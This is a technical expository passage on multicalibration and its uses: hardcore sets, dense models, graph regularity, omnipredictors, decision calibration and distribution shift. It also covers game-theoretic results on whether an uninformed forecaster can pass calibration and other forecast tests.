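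E[ f·(g − v) ] = v(1 − v)·( E[f | g = 1] − E[f | g = 0] ),

and multicalibration keeps the left-hand side below ε. With ε = 0.001, a test is right on at most about 50.6% of the hardcore set in A and 50.2% of the one in B, apart from chance in drawing the sets.

It would not work to ignore the pieces and combine all 340 inputs whose answer is 1 with 340 random inputs whose answer is 0. That set would also be balanced, but answering 1 in piece B and 0 in piece A would give the right answer on about 82% of it.

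Combining the local sets gives the original lemma. Giving the more common answer in each piece is a simple procedure, since it only has to find the piece and look up one bit. If every simple procedure is wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, then the average balance of the pieces is at least δ, and the combined set contains at least a fraction 2δ of the inputs. In the example, the procedure is wrong on 18% of inputs and the combined set contains 36% of them. The proof leaves out pieces that are very small or nearly pure, which lowers the density a little, and then restores it by adjusting the weights slightly.

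The hardcore sets may be tiny if g is not assumed to be hard. If g is simple, one piece can hold nearly all the ones and another nearly all the zeros, so both balances are close to 0. The bound on a test's success also weakens, because it divides ε by v(1 − v), which is close to 0 on these pieces.

In 2008, Omer Reingold had found a version that divides the inputs into pieces, working with Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who also proved the regularity lemma. Describing the pieces required a circuit of size exponential in a power of 1/ε and 1/δ, and this seemed unavoidable for proofs that keep dividing the inputs. The algorithms for multicalibration avoid this exponential size because they also merge pieces.

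### Dense models and pseudoentropy

The *dense model theorem* comes from number theory. Suppose that a set R is a tiny part of some domain, but no test in a given class can distinguish a random element of R from a random element of the domain. Let S contain 10% of R. The theorem guarantees that S has a dense model, which is a set M that contains about 10% of the domain and that a somewhat weaker class of tests cannot distinguish from S. Ben Green and Terence Tao used a theorem of this kind to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long sequences with equal gaps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, but they make up a fixed share of a larger collection that looks random, so they have a dense model. Endre Szemerédi had already proved that dense sets contain such sequences.

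Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan prove a stronger version by mixing random elements of S with equally many random elements of the domain. They label each element with its source and apply multicalibration to the labels. In each piece that is large and balanced enough, no test can distinguish the elements of S from those of the domain. One samples from the model by choosing a piece with probability equal to the fraction of S that lies in it, then choosing a random domain element from that piece.

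*Pseudoentropy* is the amount of randomness that something appears to have under a bounded class of tests. An answer has k bits of *min-entropy*, one measure of randomness, if the best guesser is right with probability 2^−k. In the two-piece example, each input determines its answer, so someone with unlimited computing power sees no randomness. But the best simple guess is right 82% of the time, and no simple test can distinguish the answers from flips of coins that land 1 with probability 10% in piece A and 70% in piece B. The answer therefore appears to have about 0.29 bits of min-entropy (log₂(1/0.82)). Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved that this correspondence between unpredictability and apparent randomness holds in general for short answers. For one-bit answers, it is equivalent to Holenstein's version of the hardcore lemma.

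### The same hierarchy for graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs. Dwork, Lin and colleagues treat each pair of vertices as a case, with outcome 1 if an edge joins them. A test checks whether the first vertex lies in some set A and the second in some set B. A predictor that is multiaccurate for all these tests gives the number of edges between any two sets, with an error of at most a small fraction of the number of vertex pairs. This corresponds to the *weak regularity lemma* of Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan. By the proof above, the predictor combines at most 1/(4ε²) tests, each with two vertex sets, so these sets divide the vertices into at most 2^(1/(2ε²)) parts.

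Szemerédi's regularity lemma has a stronger conclusion. It divides the vertices into parts of nearly equal size so that, for most pairs of parts, the edges between them look random. In Dwork and Tankala's definition, a pair looks random if, for any two subsets containing at least a fraction γ of their respective parts, the share of possible edges present between the subsets is within γ of the share between the whole parts. At most a fraction γ of the pairs may fail this condition. The bound on the number of parts doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but it is a tower of powers 2^2^2^… whose height is a power of 1/γ. A tower of five 2s already has nearly 20,000 digits.

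Szemerédi's condition corresponds to *strict multicalibration*, where one takes the largest advantage any test has on each level set, then averages these advantages over the level sets. In ordinary multicalibration, one averages a single test's advantage over all level sets.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues separate ordinary from strict multicalibration with an example that we can picture as a square of 100 rows and 100 columns. In row k, the first k cases have outcome 1 and the rest have outcome 0, and the predictor gives every case in the row probability k/100. Each row has one test, which picks out the row's cases with outcome 1. Every test can detect errors in only one row, so its advantage over the whole square is at most 0.005. But every row except the last has a test that detects errors there, and the largest advantage within a row averages about 1/3 across the rows. The predictor is therefore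 multicalibrated to within 0.005 but far from strictly multicalibrated. The graph property that corresponds to ordinary multicalibration lies between the other two, and Dwork, Lin and colleagues call it *intermediate regularity*.

For yes-or-no outcomes and small enough ε, rounding the predictions of a predictor that is multicalibrated to within ε² also produces a strictly multicalibrated one, with tolerance 4ε. But rounding merges level sets and may destroy their structure. In a graph, a useful level set consists of all pairs between certain parts, and a merged set may no longer have this form.

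### What calibration adds to multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy takes little computation to achieve, but a multiaccurate predictor can still tell us little about the outcomes. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a class can contain a rule that is right 75% of the time while a multiaccurate predictor for the class is useless for guessing the outcome. In one example with these properties, half the population belongs to a group S, and a pseudorandom function splits both S and its complement into halves that no test in the class can tell apart.

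| Quarter of the population | Prediction | Share with outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In S, first half | 1 | 0.5 |
| In S, second half | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outside S, first half | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outside S, second half | 0.5 | 0 |

The predictor is accurate on average both in S, where predictions and outcomes both average 0.75, and outside S, where both average 0.25. Guessing 1 for members of S and 0 for everyone else is right 75% of the time. But half the cases with any given prediction have outcome 1, so someone who sees only the predictions can guess the outcomes no better than a coin toss.

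The predictions contain information about the rule "guess 1 in S". If we label each case by tossing a coin that lands 1 with the predicted probability, the labels agree with the rule 75% of the time, exactly as often as the real outcomes do. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) makes this connection precise by proving that multiaccuracy is equivalent to an optimal form of learning from corrupted labels, in which the learned rule may be randomized.

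Adding ordinary calibration over the whole population makes the predictions useful for guessing the outcomes. Let c be any rule in the class that answers 1 or −1, and write the outcomes as 2y − 1, so they are also 1 or −1. With exact multiaccuracy and calibration,

E[ c·(2y − 1) ] = E[ c·(2p − 1) ] ≤ E|2p − 1| = E[ sign(2p − 1)·(2y − 1) ].

The first equality uses multiaccuracy, and the last uses calibration. So guessing 1 whenever the prediction is above 1/2 is at least as good as the best rule in the class. In the example, predicting 0.75 in S and 0.25 outside satisfies both conditions and recovers the 75% rule. With multiaccuracy alone, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues can give a guarantee only if the best rule is right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the thresholded predictions are right at least 80% of the time.

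The same combination gives hardcore sets of the best possible density. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues use a form of multiaccuracy that gives more weight to cases with predictions closer to 1/2. A suitable weight is 1/max(p, 1 − p), the factor that earlier raised the density of each level set. Calibration makes the average density 2·E[min(p, 1 − p)]. Thresholding the predictions is a simple procedure with error rate E[min(p, 1 − p)], which must be at least δ by the hardness assumption, so the average density is at least 2δ.

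This construction needs on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) functions from the class. The original proof from multiaccuracy needs as many but reaches only density δ. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan stated the same bound for their proof from multicalibration, but Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues find that this bound appears to be wrong and give 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) instead. With ε = δ = 0.1, the two bounds are 10⁴ and 10¹⁸, ignoring constants. Full multicalibration is still stronger, because calibrated multiaccuracy does not give a hardcore set in every piece.

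The reduction in data is smaller. Lu, Noarov and Roth show that calibrated multiaccuracy takes at least on the order of ε^(−5/2) cases, even for a single test. At ε = 0.01, this is about 100,000 cases, a tenth of what multicalibration needs. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) derives the same rate using true probabilities that rise steadily along a line, with small unknown bumps. Multiaccuracy forces the predictor to follow the slope instead of giving every case the same probability. To be calibrated too, the predictor must get most of the bumps right.

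*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) proves that the complexity of achieving even calibrated multiaccuracy can grow exponentially with the number of values an outcome can take, and that this can happen with a single very simple test. A ten-bit outcome has 1,024 values, so this growth soon matters. For pseudoentropy, the paper replaces ordinary calibration with *weight-restricted calibration*, which adds only one condition for each way of measuring entropy. Weight-restricted calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough to prove the correspondence between unpredictability and apparent randomness. For the usual measures of entropy, the complexity grows only polynomially with the number of values, and a single predictor works for all of these measures.

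## Which decisions can rely on a predictor that has passed?

People usually want a forecast to help them make a decision. Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, being without one in the rain has a loss of 0.9, and the other two combinations have no loss. If the probability of rain is v, the expected loss is 0.1·(1 − v) with the umbrella and 0.9·v without it, so carrying it is best when v is at least 0.1. But forecasts are rarely the true probabilities, so we need to know when this threshold is still the right one to apply to a forecast.

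### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibration is enough for someone who bases decisions only on the forecast. It rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, so carrying an umbrella on those days gives an average loss of 0.07 per day and leaving it gives 0.27, exactly as if each day had a 30% chance of rain. Someone who sees only the forecast can't tell these days apart, so carrying the umbrella is their best choice on all of them. The same reasoning works for every level set and every other decision.

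Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a predictor is calibrated if trusting its forecasts is the best policy in every decision problem. The proof needs only one problem, in which a person announces a number a and incurs a loss of (a − y)². Someone who trusts the forecast announces p(x), but the best announcement is the actual share of 1s in the level set. Trusting the forecast therefore raises the expected loss by the mean squared gap between the two, which is zero only if the predictor is calibrated.

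Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu use this kind of loss to measure miscalibration. Their *calibration decision loss* is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose on average by trusting the forecasts instead of making the best possible use of them. If the forecasts differ from the actual shares by ε on average, this loss is between ε² and 2ε. Suppose the forecast is always 50% but it rains on 51% of days. Someone who earns 1 for each correct guess may always guess "dry", which earns 0.02 less per day than always guessing "rain". But if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 and each is 0.01 too high, nobody loses more than about 0.0001 on average. An error changes a decision only if the decision's threshold lies between the forecast and the actual share, and few of these forecasts are that close to any one threshold.

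A person with other information may make better decisions than the forecast alone allows. Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the forecast is always 20%, so it is calibrated. Air pressure is low on half of the days, and it rains on 38% of those and on 2% of the others. The table gives the average daily loss from three rules, for the real weather and weather simulated from the forecast.

| Rule | Cost in simulated weather | Cost in real weather |
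|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Never carry | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Carry when pressure is low | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Someone who trusts the forecast always carries the umbrella, but someone with a barometer can halve their loss. Multicalibration on the two pressure groups would remove this advantage, because the threshold of 0.1 would then be the best rule within each group. People with knowledge outside the class could still do better.

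### One predictor for many decisions

A *loss function* ℓ(y, a) measures how bad action a is when the outcome is y. The usual way to learn a decision rule is to fix a loss function and search for the rule with the smallest average loss. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Omnipredictors* that one medical prediction can serve many decisions with different losses. A wrong prediction about an infectious disease matters more if the person wants to work in a nursing home than if they want to go for a walk, and future treatments will have costs that nobody knows yet.

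Adjusting a rule made for one loss may not give a good rule for another. Suppose each case consists of two positive measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the chance of outcome 1 is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If one loss makes it best to act when this chance is at least 1/2, the best rule separates the cases along the line x₂ = x₁. If another loss lowers the threshold to 1/4, the line is x₂ = 3x₁. The two lines have different slopes, so shifting one can't produce the other.

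An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that works for every loss in a family, compared with a class C of decision rules. For every loss ℓ in the family, there must be a function k that turns predictions into actions, such that for every rule c in C

E[ ℓ(y, k(p(x))) ] ≤ E[ ℓ(y, c(x)) ] + ε.

The function k depends on the loss, but choosing it requires no more data. It can usually be the best response, which picks the action that would be best if p(x) were the true probability. The true probabilities p\* are an omnipredictor for every family and every class, but learning them is generally impossible.

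*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proves that other predictors can be used instead. For any loss ℓ and any rule c in C, the proof compares the best response with c in three steps.

1. Replace the real outcomes by simulated ones. The best response k(p(x)) has nearly the same average loss on both if the predictor is calibrated, because this loss depends only on the prediction and the outcome.
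2. In the simulated world, p(x) is the true probability, so the best response is at least as good as c on every case.
3. Bring back the real outcomes for c. Its average loss changes by E[w(x)·(y − p(x))], up to sign, where w(x) = ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)). This change is small if the predictor passes the multiaccuracy test with weight w.

If each swap changes the average loss by at most ε, the best response's average loss is at most 2ε higher than that of c. In the umbrella example, the constant forecast of 20% fails at step 3 because the barometer rule has an average loss of 0.13 in simulated weather, which is worse than always carrying, but only 0.04 in real weather. A predictor that gives 38% on low-pressure days and 2% on other days passes both swaps, and the best response to it is the barometer rule.

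The third step shows which tests each family of losses needs. If every rule in C outputs yes or no, w takes only two values, so calibrated multiaccuracy on C is enough for all bounded losses. If the rules output numbers, it is still enough for squared error and for the logistic loss used in ordinary logistic regression, because w is then the rule's own output, up to sign and a constant. Other losses can require tests built from transformed rules. In preliminary experiments with several common losses, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues found that a predictor with calibrated multiaccuracy always matched the best linear predictor trained for each loss, and sometimes beat it.

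The original proof by Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues used multicalibration and covers all losses that are convex in the action and don't change too steeply. With a convex loss, the loss from the average of two actions is at most the average of their losses. Multicalibration ensures that within a typical level set, the actions of a rule c are almost uncorrelated with the outcomes. Because of convexity, replacing these actions with their average then raises the loss very little. The rule now takes one constant action per level set, and the best constant action is the best response to the prediction. This proof doesn't simulate outcomes, and it applies to some predictors that fail the swaps. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues show that multicalibration does not guarantee the swaps even for the fourth power of the error. So passing the swaps is sufficient for omniprediction but not necessary.

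### The best rule in the class and the best possible rule

An omnipredictor can be much worse than a rule outside its comparison class. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give an example in which each case is three fair coin tosses, written as bits, and the outcome is 1 if the number of ones is even. Let the comparison class C contain all weighted sums of the bits plus a constant. Each bit is independent of the outcome, so the constant prediction 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated for C. However this prediction is turned into an answer, the average absolute error is at least 1/2. But the rule "answer 1 if at least two bits are 1" is wrong in only 1/4 of cases. Counting the ones gives the right answer every time.

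The rule that is wrong 1/4 of the time uses the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5. This sum belongs to C, but its sign does not. The example also shows why the theorem requires convex losses. If the loss depends only on the sign of the action, a rule in C has loss 1/4, while the best response to the prediction still has loss 1/2.

A multicalibrated predictor can also beat every rule in its class. In another of their examples, each case has two bits. The outcome is always 1 for (0, 1), always 0 for (0, 0), and 1 with a small probability δ for (1, 0) and (1, 1). The best rule that reads a single bit is wrong 1/4 of the time, and weighted sums of the bits do no better. But any predictor that is multicalibrated on the two bits must separate (0, 1) from the other cases, and the best response to it is wrong only δ/2 of the time.

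### What omniprediction costs

Omniprediction does not strictly require multicalibration, which needs ε^−3 cases, or calibrated multiaccuracy, which needs ε^(−5/2). Researchers have therefore asked whether it can use fewer cases than multicalibration and cover more losses, as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes. But in the comparisons with linear rules studied in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026), the number of cases needed still grows quadratically with 1/ε, even if the predictor may take any form.

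Computation is a separate requirement. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) gives a method for yes-or-no outcomes that learns from n cases using on the order of n^(5/4) calls to a search procedure. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 calls for 10,000 cases. The paper's main results extend omniprediction to outcomes with more than two values, where some properties used in the yes-or-no case no longer hold.

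*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) counts calls to a subroutine named a conditional multiaccuracy oracle. About 1/ε calls are enough for smooth losses such as squared error, but losses such as absolute error take about 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, that is about 100 calls versus 10,000. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on either number by more than a constant factor if its queries and final output on each case depend only on the oracle's earlier answers for that case. The oracle itself calls a simpler multiaccuracy procedure, and it is not known how many calls to that procedure are necessary.

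Against an adversary, whether omniprediction is possible can depend on the choice of losses. A loss is *proper* if announcing the true probability minimizes the expected loss. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) proves that no online method works for all bounded proper losses, because these losses may jump at any threshold. The proof builds on a known game in which the cases are points on a line. The adversary presents the midpoint of an interval, tosses a coin for the outcome, and continues with the left or right half depending on the result. The forecaster can only guess, but when the game ends there is always some threshold that would have classified every point correctly. If the losses can't change too steeply, this obstacle disappears, but the total excess loss over T rounds must still be at least of order T^(1/3).

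Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist writing on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, doubts that such predictors are practical when there are many possible diagnoses or many measurements per patient. She notes that few empirical results exist, and that some researchers in medical risk prediction consider it utopian to expect calibration on every pattern of patient characteristics.

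### Testing only what some decisions need

A forecaster who knows what decisions people will make can aim for less than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines *decision calibration* relative to a set of losses and a set of rules that choose an action from the prediction. For each loss and each rule, the average loss must be the same on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the predictions.

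Suppose forecasts of 30% and 50% are equally common, but it rains on 50% of the days with the lower forecast and on 30% of the days with the higher one. Someone who carries an umbrella at either forecast has an average loss of 0.06, as the forecasts imply, so these errors don't matter to them. But someone who moves a party indoors when the chance of rain is at least 40% will move it only on the days when rain is less likely.

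If the rules are the best responses for the losses in the set, decision calibration ensures, by the swap argument, that a person's own best response gives them an average loss no higher than the best response for any other loss in the set would. They can also calculate their average loss before seeing any outcomes, which is useful to a hospital, for example, that may never learn what happened to some of its patients.

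The reduction in the data needed is largest when there are many possible outcomes. Full calibration for 100 diagnoses requires that, among patients given the same list of 100 probabilities, each diagnosis occurs as often as its listed probability. The data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Zhao and colleagues prove that if people choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diagnoses. Their method also led to better decisions than earlier recalibration methods on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

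Decision calibration needs little data, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that it is computationally inefficient even when there are only two actions. Zhao and colleagues warn that its guarantees hold only on average, so it doesn't show that the decision for any particular patient is right. It also doesn't cover decision rules that use the patient's record directly, which require something like multicalibration.

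### Moving to another population

A predictor may learn from one population and then serve another. Let r(x) be how many times as common a case x is in the new population as in the old one. If cases with the same record have the same chance of outcome 1 in both, the average error in the new population is

E[ r(x)·(y − p(x)) ],

where E is still the average over the old population. This is a multiaccuracy test with weight r. If the class contains r, scaled down so that its largest value is 1, the average error in the new population is at most the largest value of r times the tolerance.

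In 2022 Michael Kim and colleagues named this property *universal adaptability*. The usual alternative is to estimate r for each new population and reweight the old data accordingly. With a suitable predictor, one can instead average its predictions over the new cases, and whoever trains it doesn't need to know where people will use it. Suppose pressure is low on 90% of days in another town, so r is 1.8 for low-pressure days and 0.2 for the others. It rains on 34.4% of days there. The predictor that gives 38% and 2% gets this average right, while the constant forecast still gives 20%.

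To use the threshold of 0.1 in the new town, a person needs forecasts that are calibrated there, not just correct on average, so the tests must combine r with the prediction, as multicalibration does. A subgroup is the special case in which r is 0 outside the group. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a predictor is multicalibrated for decision trees of depth five, it is an omnipredictor on every subgroup that a tree of depth two can pick out, compared with rules that are trees of depth three. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the size of the subgroup.

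None of this helps if the relation between records and outcomes changes. If low pressure brings rain 60% of the time in the new town, we can't correct the forecasts by knowing r.

### When actions change the outcomes

All the arguments above assume that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Suppose instead that a lender charges a high interest rate when the predicted risk of default is above 25%, and a low rate otherwise. Of a certain group of borrowers, 40% default at the high rate and 10% at the low rate. Predicting a risk of either 40% or 10% for this group would be calibrated, because each prediction leads the lender to charge the rate at which that share of them default. But predicting 40% leads to four times as many defaults.

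In other situations no fixed prediction is calibrated. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 50%, and treatment lowers the risk from 80% to 10%. Any prediction of 50% or more leads to treatment and an actual risk of 10%, while any lower prediction leaves the patient untreated, with a risk of 80%.

The swap argument fails at step 3, which evaluates the rule c on the recorded outcomes. If c would have chosen different actions, some of these outcomes would have been different. If every borrower paid the high rate, the lender can't tell from its records how many would have defaulted at the low rate.

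Predictions that influence outcomes are called *performative*. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues mention that Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo have extended their framework to this setting. The argument holds again if the predictor takes the action as an input, so that it gives these borrowers a risk of 40% at the high interest rate and 10% at the low one. The simulated outcomes for each rule then depend on the actions that rule would choose. Testing such a predictor requires data on outcomes under each action, for instance from a trial that sets interest rates at random.

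## Can a forecaster pass the tests without knowing anything?

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass calibration and many other tests, even if an opponent who has studied the forecaster's method chooses each outcome. This is a worse case than a hospital that treats every high-risk patient, which can make any fixed prediction wrong without intending to. The forecaster predicts one day at a time, and the days need not come from any fixed population. In this literature, "passing" has its older meaning, that the test accepts the forecasts.

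### Calibration against an opponent

Dawid's 1982 criterion requires forecasts to be calibrated in the long run along a single sequence of days. Dawid also proved that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) recount in *A nonmanipulable test*.

In 1985 Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic method meets the criterion on every sequence. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives the standard construction. The opponent works out the next forecast from the forecaster's method, makes it rain if the forecast is below 50%, and keeps it dry otherwise. The share of rainy days is then 100% at each forecast level below 50% and 0% at every other level, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

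This opponent has to know the forecast before choosing the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra removed that advantage by letting the forecaster draw each forecast at random. The opponent may know the whole method and everything that has happened so far, but not the result of today's draw. Foster and Vohra proved that some method of this kind is calibrated whatever the weather. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it was published in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

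Hart found a short proof in 1995. In it, a forecaster plays a T-day game against a "rainmaker" and may use only N evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, …, 95% for N = 10.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve coin tosses. Each day the forecaster can work out the probability of rain given the history and announce the nearest allowed value. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2N).
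2. Chance adds a second error. If the forecaster uses a value n times, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expectation by at most about √n/2. The worst case is when all N values are equally common, and the errors then add up to about √(NT)/2, or ½·√(N/T) per day.
3. With T = N³ days, the second error is also 1/(2N), so the expected calibration error is at most 1/N.
4. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game where both players may randomize, there must then be a single strategy that does as well against every opponent.

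A thousand days are therefore enough for an error of 0.1, and a million for 0.01. The last step fails without randomization. A forecaster can reply perfectly to any given deterministic rainmaker by forecasting the coming weather with certainty, but the Oakes–Dawid opponent defeats every deterministic forecaster.

A forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology can even improve on an expert. Suppose an expert says 90% on days when it rains 60% of the time. Saying 60% on those days instead lowers the mean squared error by 0.3² = 0.09. Foster and Hart (2022) show in *Calibeating* that a forecaster who doesn't know the 60% in advance can still make this improvement, up to a small error, while forecasting day by day from only the expert's forecasts and the past weather.

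### Any finite test

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration to any test that accepts or rejects based on n forecasts and n outcomes. If someone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes, then some randomized method passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

The reason is the same reversal of the order of play. By the assumption about the test, a forecaster who knew the distribution that Nature uses to draw the n outcomes could reply well enough by announcing the probabilities it gives. A minimax theorem then implies that a single method works however Nature chooses the outcomes.

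Olszewski and Sandroni remark that this is good news for someone who only wants to be calibrated, but bad news for someone who wants to find out whether an expert knows anything. Suppose ε = 0.05, and a tester pays an expert 1 for a forecast and takes back 10 if the test rejects it. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to gain at least 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. An ignorant expert who uses Sandroni's method also expects to gain at least 0.5, whatever sequence occurs. Both accept the contract, even if they judge it by the worst case, so the tester learns nothing from their acceptance.

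### What a tester can change

The theorem assumes that the test ends in finite time, that it uses only the forecasts actually made, and that the expert may claim anything. Without some of these assumptions, there are tests that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing.

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found such a test that uses an infinite sequence of outcomes, but they assumed the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle. Olszewski and Sandroni's test doesn't need this assumption. Their expert must provide a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. The tester fixes a list of sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every sequence, such as all those that contain only zeros from some point on. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the test marks an opening stretch of each listed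 sequence, long enough that the theory gives very little probability to the other sequences that begin with it. These probabilities must add up to less than 2^−k. The test rejects the theory if the real sequence is not on the list and, for every k, begins with one of the stretches marked for that k.

The test rejects a true theory with probability zero, since the chance of rejection is below 2^−k for every k. But the marked stretches come close to every possible sequence. No matter how an ignorant expert randomizes, one can choose stretches long enough to work for nearly all the theories the expert might draw, so the test is certain to reject on some sequences.

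This test depends on the theory's forecasts for histories that never happened. Weather forecasters don't publish such forecasts, and a test that uses only the forecasts they make is called *prequential*. An ignorant expert who knows the test can fool any prequential test that reliably passes an expert who forecasts the true probabilities, even if the test can run forever. Olszewski and Sandroni show that choosing secretly among several such tests doesn't prevent this, as long as the expert knows the odds of each choice. However, no single method fools all prequential tests.

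They also make only a limited claim for their own test, because an ignorant expert is not necessarily likely to fail it. For any finite list of probability distributions, the expert can forecast in a way that makes rejection likely only on sequences that are very improbable under every distribution on the list.

A tester can instead restrict what the expert may claim. Suppose the expert must say that every day is an independent toss of the same coin, and must name the coin's chance of rain in advance. After 10,000 days, the test accepts if the share of rainy days is within 0.02 of that number. A truthful expert passes more than 99.9% of the time. But no single answer passes for two of the shares 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 1, so for at least one of these 21 shares, an ignorant expert has at most a 1 in 21 chance of passing. The minimax argument fails because Nature can choose among several coins at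 random, but the expert may not announce such a mixture.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers the larger class of theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, which does include such mixtures. It constructs a test that an ignorant expert cannot manipulate, but an expert can fail it without any finite record showing the failure.

### Limits on computing time

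Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the ignorant forecaster's computing power. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) add one, starting with forecasters that have time limit t(n). Given such a forecaster, a tester with polynomially more time can compute a sequence in which the forecaster gave each outcome a probability of at most 50%. The test rejects only if exactly this sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it a total probability below ε. It rarely rejects true forecasts, because the sequence would then have a true probability below ε. But if this sequence occurs, the slower forecaster fails. By cycling through all forecasters with the time limit, Fortnow and Vohra construct a single sequence on which every such forecaster eventually fails.

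In their second result, the forecaster needs much more time than the test. The test reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of its prime factors, such as 8,051 followed by 97 and 83, all in binary. It quickly checks that the factors are prime and multiply to 8,051. If the list is wrong, the test accepts. Otherwise, it computes the probability the forecaster gave to the 14 bits of the factors, given the number 8,051, and rejects if this probability is below ε. A forecaster who says 50% every time gives the factors a probability of 1 in 16,384 and fails if ε is 0.01.

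A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, by the same reasoning as before. An ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, including those in which the right factors follow, so it must always give the right factors a probability of at least ε. One could then factor any number by giving it to the forecaster and drawing the remaining bits from the forecasts. This would succeed after about 1/ε tries. Much of cryptography depends on there being no efficient way to do this.

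Fortnow and Vohra give an even harder test based on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a fast verifier by answering its random questions. The outcomes encode such an exchange, and to pass, the forecaster must give enough probability to the prover's correct answers. A forecaster who can always do this can solve every problem that is solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This class of problems, called PSPACE, contains NP.

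Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, reach the opposite conclusion when Nature, which produces the outcomes, is also limited to polynomial time. They prove that an ignorant polynomial-time forecaster can then pass every polynomial-time test that an informed forecaster passes with high probability.

This result is compatible with the factoring test if Nature must compute each outcome quickly from the visible record alone. In the factoring test, Nature can quickly pick two large primes, announce their product and then reveal them, but it has to remember the primes while they are still secret. If it had only the visible record, it would have to factor the product, which it could not do quickly unless factoring is easy.

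| Result | Nature | Test | Ignorant forecaster | Can the forecaster pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | No limit | Finite record, no time limit | No limit | Yes |
| Olszewski and Sandroni | No limit | Infinite record, reads the whole theory | No limit | Not on every sequence |
| Fortnow and Vohra, first result | Needs polynomially more time than the forecaster | Polynomially more time than the forecaster | Time t(n) | No |
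| Fortnow and Vohra, factoring | No limit | Linear time | Polynomial time | Only if factoring is easy |
| Chung and colleagues | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Yes |

### Choosing the forecast at which a bettor gains nothing

The minimax proofs show that a method exists but do not construct one. *Defensive forecasting* is an explicit method that works without randomization for tests that vary continuously with the forecast. Vovk and colleagues represent the test as a bettor. Before each forecast, the bettor announces a plan S to buy S(p) tickets if the forecast is p. As before, a ticket costs p and pays 1 if it rains, so the bettor gains S(p)·(y − p). The forecaster reads the plan and chooses p as follows.

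- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The bettor then makes no bet.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The bettor buys tickets at the highest possible price and cannot gain.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. The bettor sells tickets for nothing and cannot gain.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be zero somewhere, so one of the three cases always applies. The bettor's capital therefore never increases, whatever the weather. Logical inductors set their prices by a similar rule.

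As an example, take a bettor who looks for patterns in past errors. For each earlier day, the bettor multiplies the error y − p by a weight, which is 1 minus the distance between that day's forecast and the new one, and S is the sum of these products. On day 1 there are no past errors, so the forecaster may say anything. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and it rains, an error of +0.5. On day 2, S is positive everywhere, so the forecast is 1. It stays dry, an error of −1. On day 3, the bettor's plan is

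S(p) = 0.5·(1 − |p − 0.5|) − 1·(1 − |p − 1|).

| Forecast on day 3 | Tickets bought | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.09 | 0.21 |

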